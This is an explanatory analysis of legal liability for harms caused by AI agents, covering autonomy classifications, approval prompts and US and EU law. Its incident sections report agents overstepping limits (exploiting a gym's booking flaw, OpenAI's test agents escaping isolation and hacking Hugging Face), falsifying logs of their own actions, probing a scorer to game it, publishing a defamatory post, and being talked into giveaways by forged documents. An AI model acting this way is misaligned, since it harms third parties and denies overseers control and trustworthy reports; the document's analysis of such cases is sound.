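Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes moving liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. Its model is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car isn't criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode, and responsibility passes to the manufacturer or software developer. An earlier act protects that person from civil claims in a similar way.

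The reasoning is attractive because users have less control over agents that act more autonomously. A clerk who can't intervene in a payment can't take care over it, so making the clerk pay for mistakes would do little to prevent them. The developer could have added a way to stop the payment. Interface expects that a higher standard of care for its top level of autonomy would push developers to build agents with real control points, such as approval of financial transactions.

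The brief also anticipates that if less control always meant less liability, a business could choose the most autonomous agent available and blame the developer for whatever happened. Interface would therefore keep users responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it where they can.

But agents lack two things that make the car rules workable. Regulators must authorise a self-driving car before it goes on the road, and the car is either in self-driving mode or not. No authority approves agents in this way, and a user of ChatGPT Agent can move from L2 to L4 within one conversation. It's also unclear when responsibility would shift from the user. In the brief's summary, it starts to shift at level 3, but a later passage leaves it with the user at levels 1 to 3.

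Levels can also change after the sale. The bakery can raise its approval limit from $5,000 to $50,000 in a few seconds, and the developer may never know. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command. The vendor can also change the level. On 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans began using an automated check instead of routine approval prompts, unless the customer had chosen another default.

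A law that imposed heavier duties at each higher level of autonomy could also discourage changes like the automated check. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, so by Anthropic's figures the agent became both more autonomous and safer. Anthropic also reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may use the two settings for different work.

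Low autonomy doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the clerk tells an L1 agent to "clear out the old suppliers", and the agent has administrator access to the accounting system. It acts only on command, but one command could delete years of records. Interface's own five levels partly allow for this because they also consider an agent's range of functions and access to outside tools. That makes them a better guide to risk, but it leaves unclear where to put an agent with little freedom and a lot of access.

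### Can anyone certify a level?

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. That is feasible for a bank that updates its agent twice a year, but it would be unworkable for someone running OpenClaw who might install a new skill every evening.

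The proposed test first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If not, a person gives approvals, then advice, then closer help, until the agent succeeds. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test could give dangerous agents low ratings. An invoice agent that never asks anyone before paying, and often pays the wrong amount, would fail the unassisted round and get a lower level than a reliable agent. The bakery could still let it run unsupervised. For legal purposes, the test would also have to record what the agent does when nobody helps.

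The scales are inconsistent. Feng and colleagues call the user a "consultant" at level 3, while *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale that calls the AI a consultant at level 2. Staufer and colleagues treat grade 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale as equivalent to L2. The scales may converge somewhat, since *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the L1 to L5 scale. For now, a statute that referred to "level 3" would need its own definition of the term.

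### Permissions, use and capability

A law could instead classify agents by what they have permission to do. This is the easiest basis to check, because an inspector can read the settings and see whether the bakery's agent can move money. It also covers the L1 agent with administrator access. But a permission that looks narrow can be very broad in practice. Anthropic found that 43% of the Claude Code users it studied had allowed the agent to run programs in languages such as Python without asking first, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. Permissions also change as easily as autonomy does.

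The EU AI Act bases its risk tiers on how a system is used, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Classifying by use directs attention to places where mistakes hurt people most, such as hiring. It works well for a product with one purpose, but a general-purpose agent might both pay invoices and screen job applicants, and its maker may not know about either use.

Model capability is the most practical basis for duties on model providers, because there are few providers and they can test a model before releasing it. But it is a poor guide to how risky a particular agent is. Interface points out that capability makes certain actions possible, while the risk depends on the setting and on how much control the user keeps.

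An agent's permissions seem the best starting point for the duties of whoever builds or deploys it, with stricter duties for sensitive uses. Autonomy is more useful to consider after something has gone wrong. A court looking at one payment can ask who could have stopped it, what that person could see and how much time they had, without assigning the product an autonomy level.

### Who takes the blame for an approved mistake?

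Suppose the bakery's agent now asks for approval of every payment, and the clerk approves the fraudulent $3,200 invoice along with 39 real ones. The log shows the clerk's name and the time of approval. To an employer or a court, the approval can look like a human decision, even if the screen showed only a supplier's name and an amount.

The approval step has done more to record who approved an agent's actions than to reduce the risk. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command. Had the commands been real, most of the danger would have remained, but there would have been a record of a person approving each of the 910 mistakes.

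A law based on autonomy could make this worse. Interface suggests that a prompt could hand responsibility back to a user who is able and required to intervene, as when a self-driving car returns control to its driver. That is fair if the user gets enough warning and information. But to avoid liability, a developer could add prompts that keep its agent at a lower autonomy level, even if users had no time to read them.

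Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, and says regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells an agent that is more useful with fewer interruptions. Its experiment still supports the narrower point that frequent approval prompts are a weak safeguard. A rule could require approval only for a few consequential actions, such as paying a new account, and require the screen to show what has changed. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

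Regulators could also test whether approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. It also suggests planting incorrect proposals in the queue and blocking them before they take effect. If the bakery's clerk approved four out of five planted invoices, the agent would in practice be operating close to L5, even though every payment required approval.

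## What harm have agents done, and who was behind them?

The bakery and its fraudulent invoice are invented, but agents have caused real harm. They have given away a vending machine's stock, cancelled a stranger's place in a queue, attacked a volunteer's reputation and broken into another company's servers. Sometimes one company built the agent, ran it and set its task. In other cases, several parties shared those roles, or the victim couldn't find out whose agent it was.

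### A vending machine that gave away its stock

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a start-up that works on businesses run by agents. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the machine had lost money by the end of the first month, partly because staff could talk Claude into steep discounts.

In mid-November 2025 the two companies put a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Claude, under the name Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat app. Andon Labs built the hardware and connected the software, and a reporter filled the shelves. The newspaper reports that nearly 70 journalists joined the chat and tried to outwit the agent. One invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking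 that rule and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away.

By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper's headline puts the loss at only hundreds of dollars, possibly because the newspaper returned the PlayStation. Anthropic then switched to a newer model and added a second agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. This worked until a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting. Both agents accepted them as genuine, and everything was free again. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the $1,000 loss to the improved system, but the newspaper's account places it before the upgrade.

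Anthropic treated the failures as problems to fix. Logan Graham, who leads the team responsible, said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions customers use. Both models are now more than a year old.

Responsibility is easy to assign here. Everyone had agreed to the experiment, and the journalists were trying to break the agent. Anthropic and Andon Labs had let customers talk to the same agent that set the prices. A checkout that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the giveaway, whatever the journalists typed.

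### A stranger loses a place at the gym

On 10 August 2026 Australia's ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked his OpenClaw agent to book his gym classes. The agent got around the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a security flaw in the booking software and used it to remove another customer from the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. He told the agent to put the customer back, but it couldn't.

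Nobody lost more than a place in a queue, but at least four parties contributed to the incident. Andrew set the task and gave the agent access to his account. OpenClaw's volunteers published the scaffold, and Anthropic trained the model, which Willison (2026) identifies as Claude Opus 4.6. The maker of the booking software had left the flaw in place. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that any scaffold could have produced the same result and that the latest models from the top companies would usually refuse. If he is right, much of the protection for strangers depends on which model a user chooses.

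The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, responded the next day. ASD (2026) advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly those that might affect other people. It also told website owners to expect agents to find security flaws quickly and at scale. Andrew had his agent email the software provider about this flaw.

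Some readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. ASD's notice relies on the ABC's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. The flaw he described is a common type and the agent's behaviour is plausible, but most of the public evidence comes from Andrew.

### An attack by an agent with no known owner

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh turned it down because the project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution.

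The account then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched for his past contributions and personal information, and that it presented invented details as facts. The agent later posted an apology and kept proposing code to other projects.

Shambaugh thought the attack had little effect on him. He worried more about what would happen if an employer's AI system found the post while reviewing a job application, or if an agent did the same thing to someone with a secret to hide.

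Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent, which model it used or what instructions it had. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, concluded that it was running on OpenClaw, but this didn't identify anyone. People can install OpenClaw without registering, and no company can switch off every copy. Shambaugh could only ask the owner to get in touch, anonymously if necessary. He later published a post titled *The Operator Came Forward*. Relying on owners to come forward would work poorly in more serious cases, because someone whose agent had emptied a bank account would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

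It was also unclear how much the agent had done by itself. Shambaugh thought that probably no human had told it to attack him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* called it an "alleged" AI agent and noted that humans had often posed as AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A person could have ordered or written the post. An outsider can't easily tell a malicious owner from a careless one without the owner's records.

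### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents, chosen their task and run them on its own systems, so it was the model provider, agent developer, deployer and user.

The task came from ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. It gave them no direct internet access and intended them to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exchanged messages through a shared internal system and exploited flaws in it to get online. Over several days they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and obtained a limited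 amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, which the makers of ExploitGym hadn't intended. By OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

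OpenAI (2026) said in its first account that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

METR's explanation deserves more weight than OpenAI's early one because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. It isn't conclusive, because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the tested agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, so investigators can't assume that an agent's logs are accurate.

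METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, even though those incidents bear most directly on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

OpenAI says that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the system, which also erased the messages, and the tests resumed. The staff handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen agents escaping their isolation, though it could more plausibly say that nobody expected an attack on this scale.

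Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and on 21 July the company said its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been notified. The agents might have gone undetected for longer at a smaller company without a security team.

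OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training runs and tightened its controls on internet access. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and other states' attorneys general objected in a letter to the company on 4 August that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. California has since sued OpenAI.

Even here, OpenAI didn't control all the systems involved. The agents exploited unknown flaws in another company's software and passed through an application on the cloud platform Modal. Modal's chief technology officer said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the platform was secure and that a customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet.

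### Traces on other websites

The Hugging Face incident was the most serious but not the only one. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents had also turned a public wiki into a message board, and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Independent researchers then found that agents had used more than ten other sites. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) says this activity didn't amount to hacking.

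On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed Census Bureau data and two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents used only public information and that OpenAI found no sign that they had changed anything or entered private accounts. The company said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research.

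On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found agents misusing the sites of other federal agencies and several states, but it couldn't clearly trace all of them to OpenAI.

Most of these sites suffered little or no damage. But website owners see only unusual traffic, which doesn't show them who is behind it. A research lab had to piece together where the agents came from, and some have still not been traced to an operator, even though that operator may be one of the world's best-known companies.

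### When a public body runs the test

Sometimes an outside organisation, rather than the company that trained the model, runs the test that goes wrong. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber-security evaluations by outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was running its tests with internet access, and the models had reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the models' activity went beyond the intended limits of the tests, and that the conditions were unlike ordinary use.

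In such a test, the public body acts much like a deployer, since it sets the task and provides the environment the agent works in. The model provider supplies a version that attacks more readily. Both have good reason to do this, because a test with the safeguards on would show little about what a criminal could do after removing them. But the owner of an outside website gets no benefit from the test and never agreed to take part.

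Weak isolation during testing is a problem across the industry, not just at OpenAI. RMIT's *Anthropic's Claude hacks outside companies* reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access, according to Information Age.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

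These cases come from company disclosures, victims' accounts and press reports. They show that agents can cause each kind of harm, but not how often they do.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness because they draw heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database dates its entry on the newsroom vending machine to 18 December 2025, the day it says the Wall Street Journal's report appeared, but the losses had begun about a month earlier. A count of incidents by month or year would partly reflect when journalists published stories, and a jump in 2026 could be due to greater press interest as well as more harm.

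The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps another record. Its entry on the gym, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that presents Andrew's account as fact and leaves out the doubts about it. ASD, Axios and Willison also repeated the story. Someone searching for evidence would find several records of the incident, but nearly all of them trace back to Andrew.

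News coverage favours strange incidents, such as the live fish in a newsroom. A bakery whose agent paid a flour supplier twice would probably ask for its money back and tell nobody. Large AI companies may also be overrepresented, since they keep detailed logs and outside researchers watch them closely, while someone running OpenClaw at home may never learn what the agent did to a stranger.

Companies that disclose incidents risk lawsuits and embarrassment, which would keep some incidents out of the public record. Andrew Kay, of the security firm Illumio, suggested to Information Age that the summer's disclosures were also effective marketing, because a model that can break into a company looks like a powerful product. Companies seeking that benefit could make some incidents sound more impressive than they were.

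Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a rate, because nobody has counted the agents in use. OpenAI could at least provide figures for its own agents. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked the company how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. The difference between the two numbers would be the first direct measure of how much one company's public record leaves out.

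## Who pays under existing law when an agent causes harm?

Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a US appeals court that found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what the agents do. Victims therefore have to rely on rules made for employees, products, contracts and hackers.

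Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to organize its files. A start-up built the agent on a rented model, and a cloud storage company holds the files. An employee tells the agent to "clear out the duplicates". The agent mistakes two similarly named folders for copies and permanently deletes one, which held seven years of a client's records. The client, a building contractor, can no longer bill for finished work or support its tax deductions, and loses $400,000.

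The contractor would probably start with a contract claim against the bookkeeping firm. If the firm promised to keep the records safe, it broke that promise whether a person or an agent deleted them. But the contract may cap the firm's liability at a year's fees, or the firm may not have $400,000. The contractor would then need a claim against someone else in the value chain. A victim with no contract needs such a claim from the start.

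### Is the agent like an employee?

If a junior bookkeeper had carelessly deleted the records, the firm would be vicariously liable. The contractor would only have to prove that the bookkeeper was careless at work. It wouldn't matter how well the firm had trained its staff.

American agency law doesn't treat software this way, because agency requires two persons. The commentary to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The contractor therefore has to show that the firm itself was careless, for example in how it set up the agent. That may be difficult if the firm followed all the start-up's instructions.

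The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit still expects courts to use ideas from agency law to decide what a business authorised. Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions to the agent, which for software could include its settings and permissions. Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads outsiders to believe. A principal ratifies an act it hadn't authorised by knowingly accepting the benefits.

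Businesses have had little success blaming their software. Air Canada's website chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the information on its website. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies screening software, as an agent of the employers that used the software. The ruling gives some claimants a way to sue the developer as well as the deployer. It doesn't make software an agent in the legal sense, because the alleged agent was Workday, the company.

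Agency law has no obvious category for most developers. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls them "shadow principals", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The developer of a shopping agent, for example, may have given it hidden instructions to favour shops that pay the developer a commission. The developer would then influence every purchase without the knowledge of the user, who appears to be the agent's only principal. A human buyer acting for a customer would owe that customer a duty of loyalty, but Lee argues that courts have no clear basis for imposing such duties on the developer.

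Her argument is strongest for conflicts of interest like this one. It adds less in the bookkeeping case, because the start-up gained nothing from the deletion and negligence law already covers careless design. According to The Regulatory Review, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech would rely more on engineering and want agents to explain their plans to users before acting. That might have saved the contractor's records, but it would help less with hidden commissions, because the developer also controls the software that produces the explanation.

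### Contracts that an agent makes by mistake

Software can form a binding contract in the United States. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as an automated tool that acts at least partly without a person reviewing its actions at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough to cover AI agents. Under the Act, a contract isn't invalid just because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Anyone who wants to enforce the contract has to show that the action is attributable to that person, and courts have to decide what is enough to show it.

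*Acting with AI* describes a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

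Under American principles, both sides would have an argument. Heyneman had asked for access to the event, not a sponsorship. The organisers could answer that he had let the agent negotiate for him and that they couldn't see the limits of its instructions. If he had then used the sponsor's benefits, they could also have argued that he had ratified the deal.

Existing rules on mistakes offer limited help to people whose agents make them. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets an individual cancel a transaction after making a mistake when dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 100 books instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct it. The rule doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the individual's own agent. Under ordinary contract law, a party can sometimes get out of a contract if the other side knew or should have known about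 the mistake. The organisers might have suspected a mistake when an unknown person's software made a $31,000 commitment, but no seller would suspect one in the purchase of a slightly overpriced plane ticket.

*Acting with AI* proposes that courts read the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the task the user approved. This works fairly well for the Davos case, where the agent never asked Heyneman about the sponsorship. The paper acknowledges that a broad instruction can support either side's interpretation.

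According to The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Christoph Busch has warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick an agent into buying something its user didn't want. A seller who planted the instructions shouldn't be able to enforce the sale, but an honest seller who didn't know about them has a much better claim. If that claim succeeds, the user has to pay for a purchase caused by someone else's fraud.

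### Was it careless to leave out an approval step?

To win in negligence, the contractor must prove that a defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Courts sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

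B < P × L

Suppose that requiring a second employee to approve every bulk deletion would have cost the bookkeeping firm $10,000 a year in staff time and removed a 5% annual chance of losing the contractor's records. The contractor's expected loss without this step was 0.05 × $400,000, or $20,000 a year. That is twice the cost of the step, so the firm looks negligent for leaving it out.

The result depends on how often the approval step catches bad deletions. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. If the second employee caught bad deletions at that rate, the step would prevent about $2,700 of expected loss a year, much less than its $10,000 cost. The employee would have to catch at least half of them to justify that cost. A recycle bin that kept deleted files for 30 days might cost $500 a year and prevent nearly all the losses. The contractor's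 lawyer would therefore have a stronger case arguing that the company should have had a recycle bin than that it should have had an approval step.

The 5% is also hard to establish. Nobody has counted how often bookkeeping agents delete the wrong folder, and the rate may change with each new model. The start-up's incident records would be the best evidence, but the contractor may have to sue to see them. The standard of care will also change. Frankfurt Kurnit expects that running an agent with little oversight, which may seem reasonable today, could look negligent once the industry has settled on better practices.

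Even if the firm was careless, the contractor must show that the missing step would probably have saved the records. An employee who approves most dangerous commands would probably have approved this one too, in which case the firm's carelessness made no difference. Herbosch compares such problems to medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient (*Liability for AI Agents*, 2025). Some American states let patients recover for the lost chance of a better outcome. Under that approach, with a 13.6% chance that the employee would have refused, the contractor would recover about $54,000.

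The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle than any of this. In many American states, someone who suffers a purely financial loss, without injury or property damage, usually can't recover it in negligence from a company they had no contract with. The law is unsettled on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. If it doesn't, the contractor could prove that the start-up was careless and still lose. This rule is much older than AI agents, but it matters a great deal for them because so much of their work involves money and data.

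### Which party should have added the step?

Frankfurt Kurnit suggests asking who was in the best position to prevent the harm. Everyone in the value chain could have done something.

| Party | What it could have done | What it lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Train the model to ask before irreversible actions | Knowledge of the firm's files and the agent's permissions |
| Start-up | Build an approval step for bulk deletions | Knowledge of what each customer's files are worth |
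| Storage company | Keep deleted files for 30 days | Perhaps any sign that an agent was using the account |
| Bookkeeping firm | Require approval, limit permissions and keep backups | The ability to rewrite the agent |
| Employee | Give a clearer instruction | Control over the agent's settings |

The start-up seems best placed to build the approval step. Deleting the wrong files is an obvious risk for an agent that tidies files, and the start-up can write the step once for all its customers. Suppose it has 100 customers who each face the same 5% risk of the same loss. Building the step costs $50,000, and using it costs each customer $10,000 a year. The total is $1.05 million in the first year, compared with expected losses of $2 million.

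If the start-up did build the step and the bookkeeping firm turned it off to save time, most of the blame should move to the firm. It knew what the records were worth and took the risk with somebody else's property. The start-up might still share the blame if it hid the danger or made the step so tedious that most customers turned it off.

The model provider is less likely to be at fault. It may not have known that anyone would connect its model to a deletion tool. The case against it would be stronger if it had found in its own tests that the model often confused similar folder names and hadn't told the start-up.

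Several parties can be liable at once. A jury might find the start-up 60% at fault and the firm 40%. In California, each can then be liable for all of the contractor's economic loss, so the contractor can collect from whichever has the money. The defendants then settle their shares between themselves.

The contract between the firm and the start-up may change those shares. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to disclaim liability, limit damages and require human oversight as a condition of the sale. If the start-up had capped its liability at its $12,000 annual fee, the firm could bear $388,000 of the loss despite being less at fault. The cap wouldn't bind the contractor, who never agreed to it, so the contractor would have a good reason to sue the start-up directly if the rule on financial losses allows it.

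### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). That includes AI agents, but also chatbots and much simpler software.

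Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, was thinking partly of chatbots. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), she refers to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. But the bill's wording covers every company in the bookkeeping case, so none of them could escape liability by arguing that the agent made the decision by itself.

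However, AB 316 doesn't make any of them liable. California law already held people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). The contractor must still prove that lack of care, and defendants can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Amendments in September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence, according to the same analysis.

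The barred defence may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. The start-up can't argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent treating those two folders as duplicates, an argument that rests largely on the agent's autonomy. If courts accept that argument easily, AB 316 will have little effect. If they ask only whether the general kind of mistake was foreseeable, as Anat Lior proposes, the start-up will probably lose.

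### Is an agent a product?

Under product liability law, the contractor might not have to prove carelessness. It would have to show that the defendant supplied a product and that a defect in it caused the harm. American law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. Liability is strict for a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design. For design and warnings, courts mostly ask whether a safer design was feasible or a better warning was reasonable, which is close to a negligence test.

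Courts have not settled whether software is a product. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component supplier. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the question.

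The distinction between design and ideas should help victims of agents, because deleting a folder isn't the expression of an idea. The component claim could also let victims sue model providers, whose models are components of other companies' agents. But this was one trial judge's preliminary ruling about a chatbot, and other courts are free to disagree.

Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a claimant might argue an agent's design was defective because it lacked guardrails, didn't require approval for high-stakes actions or wasn't tested for foreseeable misuse. Herbosch would go further and treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable, however careful it had been. That would help only if the contractor could trace the deletion to the data, which model providers rarely publish. The American rule against recovering purely financial losses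 also applies to most product claims.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An agent sold before then remains under the old rules, which date from 1985. A claimant under the new directive doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as long as the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can be liable for defects that its later updates introduce. These rules suit agents because their makers keep the logs and often change the software after selling it.

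The directive still wouldn't help the contractor, even if it were a European company. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Data used for professional purposes doesn't count. If the same agent had deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim, but Heyneman couldn't recover the price of an unwanted sponsorship. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would protect many volunteers who publish agent software, but not a company that sells a product containing it.

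### Hacking law and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal criminal law against hacking, also lets victims sue. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the claimant must prove the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorisation, and obtained information. The claimant must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

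Intent is hard to prove when the agent decided on its own to break in. The Australian whose agent removed a stranger from a gym waitlist had only asked whether it could move him up. An American prosecutor would have to show that he meant the agent to enter parts of the system that were closed to him. OpenAI could also argue that it never intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, since it had tried to keep the agents offline. Even the CFAA's offences of recklessly or carelessly causing damage require intentional access. The stranger and Hugging Face would have a better chance if they sued for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

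Amazon's suit against Perplexity raised the different question of whose access it was when Perplexity's agent entered Amazon's site. Before the launch of Perplexity's Comet browser, Amazon had told Perplexity that the company's AI products weren't welcome in Amazon's store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label Comet's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block the browser's agent. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's site.

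The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. The agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step. The judges held that the agent is a tool and that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

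The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could turn ordinary users of AI browsers into criminals. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. McCarthy, who had criticised the district court's decision, considers the appeal ruling a clear improvement. The ruling is also narrow, as the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the agent's actions and noted that Amazon can still regulate access to its site through its terms of service for users.

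The ruling depends heavily on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray warns that an agent whose developer's servers contact a website directly might get a different result. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI may have less protection than Perplexity when a user asks for the same pair of shoes. Amazon has the same objections to both agents, but the law may treat them differently because the statute is about access to computers.

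Treating the shopper as the one who accesses the site could also create legal risk for shoppers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who hosts the blog where McCarthy was writing, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. He sees a risk that people will unknowingly break the terms of websites they visit through an agent. He also recognises that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that website owners need some power to keep out hostile traffic.

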